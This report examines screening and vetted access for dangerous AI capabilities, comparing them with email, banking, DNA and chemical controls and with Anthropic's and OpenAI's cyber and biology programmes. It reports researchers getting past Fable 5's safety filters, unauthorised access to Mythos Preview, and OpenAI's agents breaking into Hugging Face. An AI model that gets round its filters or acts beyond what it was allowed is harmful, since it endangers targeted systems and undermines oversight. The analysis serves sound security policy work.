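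For about two weeks in June 2026, an export-control order restricted access to two models much more broadly. On 12 June, the US government told Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. To comply, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer. It had asked only some users for ID, so it probably had no quick way to tell who was a US citizen.

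The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model, and advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. Such checks would help a company obey a similar order without cutting off everyone, but they would not help it distinguish American misusers from other American customers.

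## How have price and screening worked against abuse in other industries?

AI companies have checked customers' identities for less than two years, which is too short a time to show how much misuse the checks prevent. Other industries have controlled access for longer. Banks and the agents who set up companies must identify their clients, DNA suppliers check who is ordering, and European shops may not sell certain chemicals to the public. There is less evidence about price, because the best-known proposal, a charge on every email, was never widely adopted.

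### A charge on every email

In 1992 Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that a sender's computer should solve a puzzle before the recipient accepts a message. Solving the puzzle takes processing time, while checking the answer takes almost none. Someone who sends a few dozen emails a day would hardly notice, but a spammer would run out of computer time. The idea became known as proof of work, and it works like a fee on each message, except that the sender spends computing time instead of money.

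Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard a proof-of-work puzzle would have to be to make spam unprofitable while still letting the average computer send its legitimate email. They estimated that volume at about 60 emails a day, excluding mailing lists, which they assumed would be exempt.

A spammer's computer cost about $1 a day to run, and Laurie and Clayton assumed that the spammer wanted to earn another dollar from it. Spammers then charged advertisers about 0.005 cents per message, so a limit just under 40,000 messages a day would have made the business unattractive. But the price would probably rise once spam became scarcer, and advertisers had paid 0.1 cents in the past. With about three sales per 100,000 messages, they could afford that again if each sale earned them more than $33, as fake medicines and mortgage leads did. At 0.1 cents,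 a spammer would need to send only 2,000 messages a day to cover the computer and earn the extra dollar, so each puzzle would have to take at least 43 seconds. A limit of 2,000 is 33 times the average user's 60 emails a day, but the margin falls to about eight times if spammers buy faster machines.

Many spammers used viruses to take control of strangers' computers, so the owners paid for the hardware and electricity. Laurie and Clayton assumed a pool of a million hijacked computers. To keep spam down to 1% of legitimate email, each computer could send no more than 250 messages a day, which requires a puzzle that takes nearly six minutes per message. An honest user would then need almost six hours of computing to send 60 emails.

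Laurie and Clayton compared these limits with the logs of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider on one weekday. Most customers sent very little email, but a limit of four times the average would have stopped 1.56% of them from sending some of their email, and a limit of eight times the average would have stopped 0.62%. Many people switch on a computer only shortly before they send email, so Laurie and Clayton also looked at hourly rates and found that the puzzles would have delayed between 5% and 13% of legitimate users. The best commercial spam filters already cut spam to the equivalent of 6% of legitimate email without making senders solve puzzles.

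Charging for email instead of requiring senders' computers to do work would have avoided the problem of unequal computer speeds, but Laurie and Clayton estimated in their conference slides that a one-cent stamp would cost $91 billion a year.

The calculation assumes the same puzzle for every message, but defenders of the approach suggested variations. Adam Back, who invented the best-known puzzle scheme, pointed to a plan that would require a puzzle only for the first message between strangers. Laurie (2004), in *Proof-of-work analysis*, accepted that this might change the numbers but thought it would make the system much more complicated. Camp and Liu suggested giving easier puzzles to senders with a good reputation. CircleID reports that they also observed that a computer which suddenly starts sending email has at least a 95% chance of sending spam. It also reports that Dwork herself agreed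 that hijacked machines had made the original scheme unusable.

Two lessons from this apply to AI models. First, a price deters only people who pay it themselves. Someone who uses a stolen account spends the owner's money, just as the spammer spent other people's electricity. Second, a uniform price can separate harmful users from honest ones only if their usage differs enormously. In Laurie and Clayton's example, each hijacked computer would have had to send 47,000 messages a day to keep spam at its 2004 level. That is nearly 800 times the average for honest use, yet a uniform charge still couldn't separate the two groups acceptably. The ransomware crew described earlier spends about $1,400 a month on a model, which doesn't distinguish it from a small software firm.

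The reputation idea applies less well to AI. Providers give new accounts lower limits, but far fewer than 95% of new customers misuse the models, so a strict rule for newcomers would mostly affect innocent people.

### Asking thousands of firms for an anonymous company

A criminal can open bank accounts and move money in the name of a company that nobody can trace to him. International standards therefore require the firms that set up companies to identify the real owner. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether firms do this. They posed as 21 fictitious consultants and sent 7,466 requests to 3,773 firms in 182 countries, asking what a company would cost and which identity documents they would need to provide.

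The researchers assigned the consultants to firms at random. Some came from small, rich countries with little corruption. Others came from West Africa or Central Asia and worked in government procurement, which should have suggested bribery. A third group came from countries that people associate with terrorism and worked for a charity in Saudi Arabia. Because the assignment was random, any differences in the replies beyond chance must come from the consultants' profiles.

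Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for certified identity documents and 22% asked for no documents at all. Of all requests, including those that received no answer, 8.4% led to an offer of an untraceable company, so a customer would have to approach about 12 firms on average to get one. The table shows how this number of firms varied with the customer.

| Customer's profile | Firms to approach outside the US | Firms to approach in the US |
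|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 11.5 | 9.0 |
| Signs of corruption | 11.3 | 9.9 |
| Signs of terrorist financing | 18.5 | 17.4 |

Signs of corruption made almost no difference to how the firms treated customers, but signs of terrorism mostly led firms to avoid customers instead of examining them. *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014) reports that the terrorist profile reduced both offers of anonymous companies and the proportion of firms that asked for proper identification.

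In the United States, 77% of requests went unanswered. The researchers then sent the silent firms a harmless question, and most did not answer that either, which suggests that their silence was not a form of screening. Among US firms that did reply, 41.5% required no documents.

US firms were somewhat stricter when the email mentioned that the IRS, the US tax authority, enforced the rules, and the number of firms a customer would have to approach rose from 9.5 to 13.2. Mentioning the international rules had no effect, and offering to pay extra made firms less likely to demand certified documents. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) found that a customer would have to approach more than 25 firms in tax havens, compared with about 10 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The havens had tightened their laws under foreign pressure, and their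 firms seem to have complied. In many other places nobody regulates these firms, and no full list of them exists.

The researchers repeated the test in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 requests. By their count, the share of requests that produced an untraceable company rose from 8.7% to 10%, while full compliance fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. Findley and colleagues give the decline little weight because the pool of firms had changed, but they conclude that a decade of new ownership rules brought no visible improvement. Several countries had set up public registers of owners in the meantime but did not require proof from the people filing, and the British register included a false entry for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven.

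Banks were hardly better at telling customers apart. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) describes a related experiment in which the researchers formed 12 real shell companies and tried to open accounts for them at 5,000 banks and through 7,000 intermediaries. Signs of terrorism led to more refusals and more unanswered requests. Otherwise, the banks barely distinguished between risky and harmless companies, or between companies that claimed high and low revenue. In *Banking bad?* (2024), Findley, Nielson and Sharman think banks most likely follow routines without weighing risk or reward.

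These experiments counted offers made by email, so they may have missed firms that would have asked for documents later. They also show only whether sellers ask who a customer is, which is easier than working out what the customer intends. An AI company that automates its identity check would probably apply it more consistently than thousands of small firms do. The finding about risk is more worrying for AI, because people with a legal duty to look harder at suspicious customers mostly didn't, and a reviewer with a long queue of flagged accounts could fall into the same habit.

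Screening also works better when there are fewer sellers. If each firm has an 8.4% chance of making an improper offer, a customer who tries 25 firms has an 89% chance of receiving one, while a customer who can try only five has a 36% chance. Few companies offer a frontier model, so a misuser has few developers to try, but unauthorised resellers increase the number of sellers.

### Is intercepted money the right measure?

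A bank can follow every rule about identifying customers without reducing crime. The usual way to judge the wider system is to compare the money authorities intercept with the money criminals make. Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) found an effect on criminal finances of less than 0.1%. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes the estimate in more detail. Authorities intercept about $3 billion out of $3 trillion a year, while banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance. FREE Policy Briefs cites an older United Nations figure, which puts interception at 0.2% of the proceeds laundered through the financial system. Pol admits that the data are poorly validated.

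Even a correct figure for interception could mislead, because it leaves out deterrence. Suppose criminals pay launderers 10% of their takings and strict rules push the fee to 20%. If all of the $3 trillion needed laundering, criminals would lose another $300 billion a year, even if the police seized nothing. A fraud that was barely profitable before would no longer be worth committing. In principle, the price of laundering and the amount of crime are better measures.

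*How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?* (Nazzari and Reuter, 2025) reviewed the research and found no evidence that anti-money-laundering controls are reducing laundering or making it harder or more expensive. It did find that they help investigators. According to Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025), reports of suspicious transactions often add detail or corroboration to cases against drug traffickers and people smugglers. The controls are therefore more useful for catching criminals the police already suspect than for keeping criminals out of banks.

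Official measures of anti-money-laundering controls often count activity, such as the number of reports that banks file. Banks have good reason to report too much, since they risk a fine for missing a case and usually nothing for filing a pointless report. TD Bank's compliance programme had looked adequate on paper, according to The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026), but the bank pleaded guilty in 2024 after failing to monitor $18.3 trillion of transactions over ten years. In April 2026 the US Treasury proposed judging banks' programmes more by outcomes than by procedures.

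AI companies' counts of banned accounts have the same weakness as banks' counts of reports. The resale price of a working account would be a better measure of screening, because it should rise if screening makes misuse harder.

Banks also have a conflict of interest that AI companies share only in part. A launderer's business can be very profitable for a bank, whereas a ransomware crew that spends $1,400 a month is worth almost nothing to a large AI provider. Resellers and distillers can be worth much more. At the 3 cents per exchange assumed earlier, the 29 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba would have been worth about $870,000.

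### DNA orders

Synthetic DNA is much closer to a dangerous capability than a bank account is. A customer sends a genetic sequence to a firm, which makes the DNA and ships it. Most orders are for routine research, but a few are for sequences from dangerous pathogens or toxins, which the industry calls "sequences of concern".

Under the voluntary practice in the US government's 2024 framework, a supplier compares each order with known sequences of concern and collects every customer's name, institution and address. Only orders that contain such a sequence require the supplier to verify that the customer has a legitimate use for it (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2025). This narrow kind of screening works best when misusers are rare. Suppliers vouched for their own compliance. Eurofins Genomics Blue Heron, for example, states on its website that it complies with the framework.

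Testing suggests that many DNA suppliers were not catching dangerous orders. In 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, placed test orders that screening should have stopped. Of 38 suppliers, 36 shipped them. This was one set of difficult orders, so the test does not measure how the suppliers would treat an obvious request, but someone with bad intentions might not make one.

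The United States replaced the framework on 5 November 2026. Researchers with federal life-science funding will have to buy from approved suppliers, which must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) with software that NIST, a government standards institute, has verified. Suppliers must also verify their customers, report flagged orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The rules also cover benchtop machines that print DNA, which must not run any job that verified software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

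NIST will test suppliers as well as the software, so the policy no longer depends on suppliers' own assurances. A violation can cost a researcher federal funding for up to five years and can count against the whole institution. But the policy does not take full effect until October 2027, and it does not bind companies or individuals who work without federal money. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Bills in both houses of Congress would cover the rest of the market. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and says foreign suppliers may adopt US standards to keep their American customers.

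The gap matters because a buyer whom one supplier refuses can try the next. Let *g* be the chance that any given supplier fills a dangerous order, and *k* the chance that a refusal leads to a report which stops the buyer from trying again. The chance that the buyer succeeds before being stopped is

*g* / (*g* + (1 − *g*) × *k*)

If nobody reports refusals, *k* is zero and a persistent buyer eventually succeeds. If one supplier in five would fill the order and half of refusals lead to an effective report, the buyer's chance of success falls to a third. At the failure rate in the 2023 test, reporting hardly helps, because the buyer succeeds 95% of the time even if every refusal leads to an arrest.

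*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out goals for the biosecurity group Sentinel Bio. By 2030, more than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. Another goal is to keep would-be attackers unsure which suppliers are lax, so that each attempt carries a risk.

Feldman and colleagues suggest that AI providers share lists of banned customers. The formula supports this only if most providers of comparable models would already refuse a dangerous request.

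### Explosives precursors

Some chemicals that people use to bleach hair, clean pools or fertilise fields can also go into home-made explosives. Until 2014, rules on selling them differed across the European Union, and in many countries the public could buy them freely. From September 2014, Regulation 98/2013 banned sales to the public above set concentrations, though each country could still allow sales to licensed buyers or, for some substances, to buyers whose purchases were registered.

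A second law, Regulation 2019/1148, ended the registration option in February 2021. Countries may still license some of the substances. An applicant needs a legitimate reason, and the authorities consider any criminal record and whether a weaker product would work. Businesses can buy without a licence, but the seller must check the customer's identity, trade and intended use. Shops and online marketplaces must report suspicious purchases and attempted purchases within 24 hours.

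It is hard to tell how much this has prevented. Attackers used home-made explosives in Paris in 2015, Brussels in 2016 and Manchester in 2017, all after the first ban took effect, so the ban did not stop organised and determined groups. Nobody can count the would-be attackers who gave up, and such attacks are too rare for a simple before-and-after comparison to reveal even a large effect. Legislators wrote in the preamble to the 2019 law that the first regulation had reduced the threat but needed strengthening, though this was their judgement rather than a measurement.

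Reporting can fail even when a report reaches the security service. In Norway, customs officers passed Anders Behring Breivik's name to the service after he bought a small amount of material from a Polish chemical supplier. The service had not acted on it by July 2011, when his bomb in Oslo killed eight people. His purchase was probably one of many innocent-looking ones on the list, which is another form of the base-rate problem.

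The change from registration to licences is still relevant to AI, because most identity checks on AI customers resemble a register of buyers, which helps the police after an attack. Vetted access is closer to a licence, which requires the buyer to show a need beforehand.

### Which features do hosted models share?

None of the four cases proves that screening greatly reduced serious harm, but they suggest which features make a check harder to avoid. Hosted models have some of those features.

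| Feature | Why it helps | Do hosted frontier models have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Few sellers | A refused buyer soon runs out of alternatives | Yes among developers, less so with resellers |
| A physical product | The buyer needs a delivery address, and the seller can inspect the order | No |
| Slow delivery | Staff can hold a doubtful order | Usually no, because answers arrive in seconds |
| Legal duties with penalties | Careless sellers do not gain an advantage | Only in part |
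| Shared reports | A refusal by one seller warns others | Only occasionally |
| Sight of later use | The seller can correct a mistaken approval | Yes |

Legal duties seem to matter most when a seller expects someone to enforce them. The tax havens' better record and the effect of mentioning the IRS both suggest this, while the general international rules made no difference. American AI companies have a duty of this kind under sanctions law, but it covers only people and firms on government lists.

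AI companies could copy some of the features they lack. A waiting period before a customer can use the riskiest capabilities would give staff time to check the customer, as a DNA supplier can before it ships an order. Reports shared between providers would need rules on evidence and appeals to protect customers reported by mistake.

AI companies can see how customers use their products, which is their largest advantage over firms that sell DNA or chemicals and lose track of them after shipping. Banks have the same advantage and have often failed to use it. Monitoring also helps less when a misuser needs only a few answers. A provider can stop a distillation campaign halfway through by closing the account, but it cannot take back the one answer that a small group needed for a weapon. Screening such a group before giving it access matters as much as screening a customer who orders DNA.

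## What have vetted-access programmes achieved, and where have they failed?

Anthropic and OpenAI check some customers before giving them access to the model abilities most useful for attacks or weapons. Their largest vetted-access programmes are for cybersecurity, and smaller ones cover biology. Members have found thousands of serious software flaws, although the published figures confirm far fewer repairs. Both companies have also made mistakes in controlling access. Outsiders used Anthropic's most restricted model from the day the company announced it, and OpenAI withdrew some approvals because of a fault in its checks.

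### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, after concluding that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon, and wanted the organisations behind important software to fix its flaws first. The eleven launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations also got access. They could use the model to search their own code and open-source code for flaws, and to test their systems by attacking them.

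In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements before it could use the model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most partners' software could affect more than 100 million people. Techzine, citing the Financial Times, reported that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had also joined.

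Anthropic chose members by the importance of their software, so a repair by one of them protects many other people. This also meant that Anthropic had to assess only a couple of hundred organisations, many of them well known. But it expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need such tools, which was too many to hand-pick.

### How Anthropic checks applicants

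Security teams outside Glasswing can apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which at first relaxed safeguards only on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models. In October 2026 Anthropic added Mythos models and divided the programme into three tiers, and Glasswing members moved into the highest tier. The table shows the rules as of early December, from Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program*.

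| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Approved users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but longer at present because of demand |
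| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Applicants for Defense Access prove their identity, describe their security work and accept the terms. Red Team Access requires evidence of past work. A testing firm can show a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, proof of a recent job and two testers with professional certificates, among other things. Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up itself and usually rejects a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot.

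This is the kind of hurdle that Nichols and Zeckhauser favoured. A genuine testing firm already has the documents, while an impostor might need a year or more to acquire them. The hurdle is lower for someone who already works at such a firm and wants to misuse the model. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, which helps honest people who forgot a document but also lets an impostor try repeatedly.

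Anthropic considers more than whether an applicant is honest. The October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* lists the risk that someone could divert the capability or compel an organisation to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. It reviews every new application for Specialized Access with the US government.

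Organisations in the two higher tiers must run background checks, use devices they control and restrict outgoing network traffic. They vouch for these measures themselves, much as DNA suppliers vouched for their own screening under the old US framework. Anthropic enforces other rules through its software. On its API platform, for example, an organisation that exceeds its limit on approved users loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit. No tier permits extortion, attacks that knock a service offline or mass destruction of data.

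### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI started its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026, two months before Glasswing. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that the company decided to consider who was asking because filters cannot reliably tell a program's owner from an attacker. Individuals could verify their identity through an automated check, and a few organisations got more permissive models.

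The programme grew quickly. In April, OpenAI was expanding it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). Members in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI had trained to refuse fewer security requests. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names Bank of America, Cloudflare and CrowdStrike among the companies that signed up.

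OpenAI wanted to admit people by clear criteria and automate the decisions over time, because it did not think a company should decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. Anthropic began with the organisations whose software mattered most. With either approach, an AI company sets the criteria. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) says that competitive advantage in security once came largely from talent, data and infrastructure, and now also depends on access to models.

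In August, OpenAI introduced two tiers under the name Daybreak. Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general-purpose models with fewer safeguards, and Red adds models trained for security research. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) lists the controls on both: identity checks, account security, monitoring, limits on approved uses, and legal attestations, in which members vouch for the information they gave OpenAI and for how they will use the models.

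OpenAI then made it harder to use someone else's approval. Individual members need a hardware security key, a physical device they must have with them to log in, and existing members had until 1 October to get one. Organisations already in Red need separate approval for the most restricted model, GPT-6 Cyber, and OpenAI accepts requests only from network addresses on an approved list. These measures mean that a stolen password is not enough to gain access, and they should make approved accounts harder to resell than the $30 accounts discussed earlier, but they do not stop an approved person from misusing the model.

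### Biology

GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's family of models for biology and drug discovery, has been available only to vetted organisations since its launch in April 2026. At first, only business customers in the United States were eligible. OpenAI opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide in September, according to an update to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Applicants must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have their own controls against misuse, and limit access to approved users in a secure environment.

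OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind programme has two tiers. Discovery provides an older model, with stricter monitoring, for everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments. Research includes the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which only a limited set of organisations can use. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* says that approval for one university laboratory does not extend to others, and that members may not build the model into products for outside customers.

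A separate programme relaxes the biology safeguards on OpenAI's ordinary models. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires an organisation to have a way for staff to report misconduct, name someone to oversee access, and tell OpenAI about any suspected misuse or unauthorised use within 24 hours. The organisation must also cover OpenAI's costs if outsiders claim damages because someone broke the terms using the organisation's login details, unless it is a government body that cannot legally agree to this. This liability works like the deposit discussed in the second section, except that honest members do not have to tie up any money. It gives a university or drug company a strong reason to supervise its staff, but would do little to deter a front company with no assets.

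Anthropic moved more slowly. In August, it had just enrolled the first participants in a life sciences programme that it was setting up with the US government. The programme was still invitation-only in early September, according to IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026). Researchers can now apply for Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program. Approval for cybersecurity does not relax the biology safeguards, so a penetration tester with Red Team Access gets no extra help with pathogens.

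### What does approval unlock?

OpenAI measured how often its models complete advanced security requests, such as developing a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, the standard model, completed 1.5% of them, and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red access, completed 95.0%. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, had completed 57.3%, and security researchers had complained about its refusals.

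Blue makes so little difference on this test because it removes only one of OpenAI's two protections on Sol. It removes the filters around the model, which block some requests, but the model is still trained to refuse others. Red gives members a different model that OpenAI has trained to refuse less.

The test measures how often a model responds to requests that OpenAI selected, not how much damage it could do. On ExploitBench, where a model must turn a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a full exploit, Sol with Blue access did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber in the standard setting. Blue members can therefore get considerable offensive ability despite the 2.0% figure. Red access mainly permits more kinds of work, and also improves performance on certain specialised tasks.

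Anthropic's two top products show even more clearly that vetting, not price, separates the public from approved users. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are one model sold at one price. Their predecessors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, also shared a price when they came out in June. For price alone to deter the ransomware crew described earlier, Anthropic would have to charge about 78 times as much for Mythos 5.2 as it does now, assuming the crew's success rate stayed the same.

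Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that cybersecurity requests that Fable's safeguards flag still usually go to Opus 4.8, while flagged biology requests go to Opus 5. This has little effect on most other users. On a test of scientific computing tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks that triggered the safeguards.

The drawback of using one model for both products is that anyone who gets past Fable's filters has, for that request, the same model as a vetted member. In June, researchers at Amazon found a way to get past the filters and used Fable 5 to identify software flaws, which led to the export-control order described earlier. ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules* reports that Anthropic then trained a better filter, which blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. OpenAI's arrangement is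 less exposed to this kind of failure. Even without Sol's filters, as in Blue, the model refused 98% of advanced requests on OpenAI's test.

### Results without direct access to the model

Since August, Anthropic has let some defenders benefit from Mythos without letting them instruct it, so a hospital, for example, can receive a patch but cannot ask for an exploit. Business customers can run Claude Security, which uses Mythos to scan their code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. Other security companies are building Mythos into their own products in a similar way. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can steer the model directly.

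OpenAI has a similar scheme. Partner companies can put its security models inside products that do a limited task, or have their own trained staff operate the models and deliver the results to customers. Accenture, IBM and Cisco are among the partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*.

The provider then has to vet a few dozen security firms instead of all those firms' customers, which avoids much of the base-rate problem. But the results can include a list of unfixed flaws, which would be useful to an attacker, so the provider or its partner still has to make sure that customers scan only code they are responsible for. Anthropic has been cautious about products that let customers prompt the model freely, and was not yet accepting applications for them in early December.

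### How many flaws did members find and fix?

After about six weeks of Project Glasswing, Anthropic announced that its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Most partners had found hundreds each. The internet company Cloudflare, for example, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them that serious. Anthropic did not break the total down by partner or say how many flaws had been fixed, because it keeps details of flaws private until users have had time to install the fixes.

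Anthropic published much more about its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects, which it counted separately. The table tracks the serious flaws from discovery to repair, as of 22 May.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by security experts | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real flaws | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
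| Patched | 75 |

The model usually found real flaws but often overrated their severity. Of the findings experts checked, they confirmed 91% as real and 62% as high or critical. If the partners' total of 10,000 was also based on the model's own ratings, and experts confirmed the same share, it would fall to about 6,200, which is still a large number for six weeks.

Only 14% of the serious flaws Anthropic reported were patched. Across all severities, the Cloud Security Alliance counted 1,596 reports to 281 projects and 97 confirmed patches, or 6% of the reports. The security expert Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost nothing had been fixed and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust data it would not release. He also denied that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws.

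Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Many reports were recent, and maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Some maintainers had probably fixed flaws without announcing it. Many, often volunteers, could not keep up, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. The first two reasons suggest that the final figure will be higher, but the third limits what the programme can achieve. Access to a better model does little for security if nobody has time to fix the flaws it finds, and attackers could steal the growing list of unfixed flaws.

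Firefox is the best-documented success. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of the browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. This is evidence against Schneier's view of the model, but it isn't conclusive because Mozilla may also have searched harder with Mythos Preview. Unlike most open-source projects, Mozilla has paid staff who can repair its code.

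Some of the largest published counts of repairs come from tools that did not use a restricted model. Customers of Claude Security patched more than 2,100 flaws of all kinds in the product's first three weeks, using the publicly available Opus 4.7. By mid-April, OpenAI's Codex Security had helped fix more than 3,000 high or critical flaws. These companies were mostly repairing their own software, so the figures do not show that the public models were better at finding flaws. They do suggest that defenders could fix many flaws without special access, and that the benefit of a vetted programme is what its members fixed beyond what they would have fixed without it. Nobody has published an estimate of that benefit.

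OpenAI has reported that its own researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that an attacker could have combined, and that Google fixed the problem. It says they also found more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system that could give an attacker greater control of a machine. In August they were still working with others to get these fixed.

Both companies now fund the repair work. Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security organisations at the launch of Glasswing, and in August it set up a $35 million fund of usage credits for the same purpose. OpenAI committed $10 million in credits. Credits pay for a model to draft patches, but a maintainer still has to review the patches.

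### Outsiders with Mythos Preview

A handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. They were still using it regularly two weeks later, when Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) revealed the breach, based on documents and an anonymous source. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*).

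The reports describe people using the hosted model, not copying its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off their access. But two weeks of access is a long time when the model can write an exploit in half an hour. If the group did no damage, that was by choice, and a ransomware crew with the same access might have used it to attack people.

David Lindner, the head of information security at the software firm Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. Even a small risk per person makes a leak likely in a group that large. If 3,000 people each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing on their access within a year, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them will, compared with about 2.5% for a group of 25.

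Anthropic's October limits on approved users therefore lower each member's risk of a leak, but they do less for the programme as a whole. Two hundred organisations with 25 users each would still have 5,000 users in total, and at the same odds, the chance of a year without a leak would be less than 1%. A provider that admits this many people has to plan for some leaks and try to notice them within hours.

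Anthropic's newer rules on devices, networks and background checks should make it harder for a member's staff to share access. But the people who gained access in April reportedly did so through a company that worked for Anthropic, not through a Glasswing partner, so rules for members would not necessarily have stopped them. A provider also has to apply similar rules to its own staff and contractors, who do not go through the application process.

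### Approvals that OpenAI took back

OpenAI's known failure was in its identity check. In a help page from late 2026, OpenAI says it corrected a technical issue in its verification process and removed access from the individual Blue accounts affected. It invited those members to apply again but did not promise to approve them. It did not say how many accounts were affected, or whether the fault had let in anyone who should have failed the check.

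The division into tiers probably limited the damage, because the fault affected individual Blue members, whose access did not include the specialised Cyber models. But the repair disrupted honest members, who lost tools they relied on and had to prove their eligibility again.

Vetting customers also does not prevent the model itself from acting harmfully, so an honest penetration tester's AI agent could still carry out an attack the tester did not intend. Shortly before OpenAI introduced the two Daybreak tiers, its own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved, but acknowledged that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks from misaligned behaviour as well as from misuse. It now strongly encourages Daybreak members to use a setting in which an automatic reviewer checks risky actions before the agent carries them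 out.

### Why a lack of reported attacks proves little

Anthropic's May and June updates on Glasswing and OpenAI's August account of Daybreak mention no attack by an approved member. This is little evidence that vetting works, because the reports would probably look much the same if it had no effect.

The main reason is that the programmes are small and misusers are rare. Suppose one customer in 10,000 is a misuser, as in the earlier example. Among 200 organisations picked at random, the expected number of misusers is 0.02, so there would almost certainly be none even without any vetting. Among 5,000 individuals, there would still be a 61% chance of finding none. A statistical rule of thumb makes the same point in reverse. If none of *n* members turns out to be a misuser, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as

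3 / *n*

which for 200 members is 1.5%, or 150 times the rate assumed for ordinary customers. If the provider notices only one case of misuse in five, the upper limit rises to about 7.5%.

A provider's ability to notice misuse depends on how much of its customers' activity it can see. OpenAI warned in April that it might restrict its more permissive models where it does not retain customers' data or where customers use the models through another company's platform, because it can see less of what they are doing. Anthropic normally requires members to let it keep their data, but makes exceptions. Anthropic currently admits only organisations with such an exception on Amazon's Bedrock platform, which does not yet support human review of flagged requests. An attack could also come months after a member used the model to find a flaw, with nothing to connect the two.

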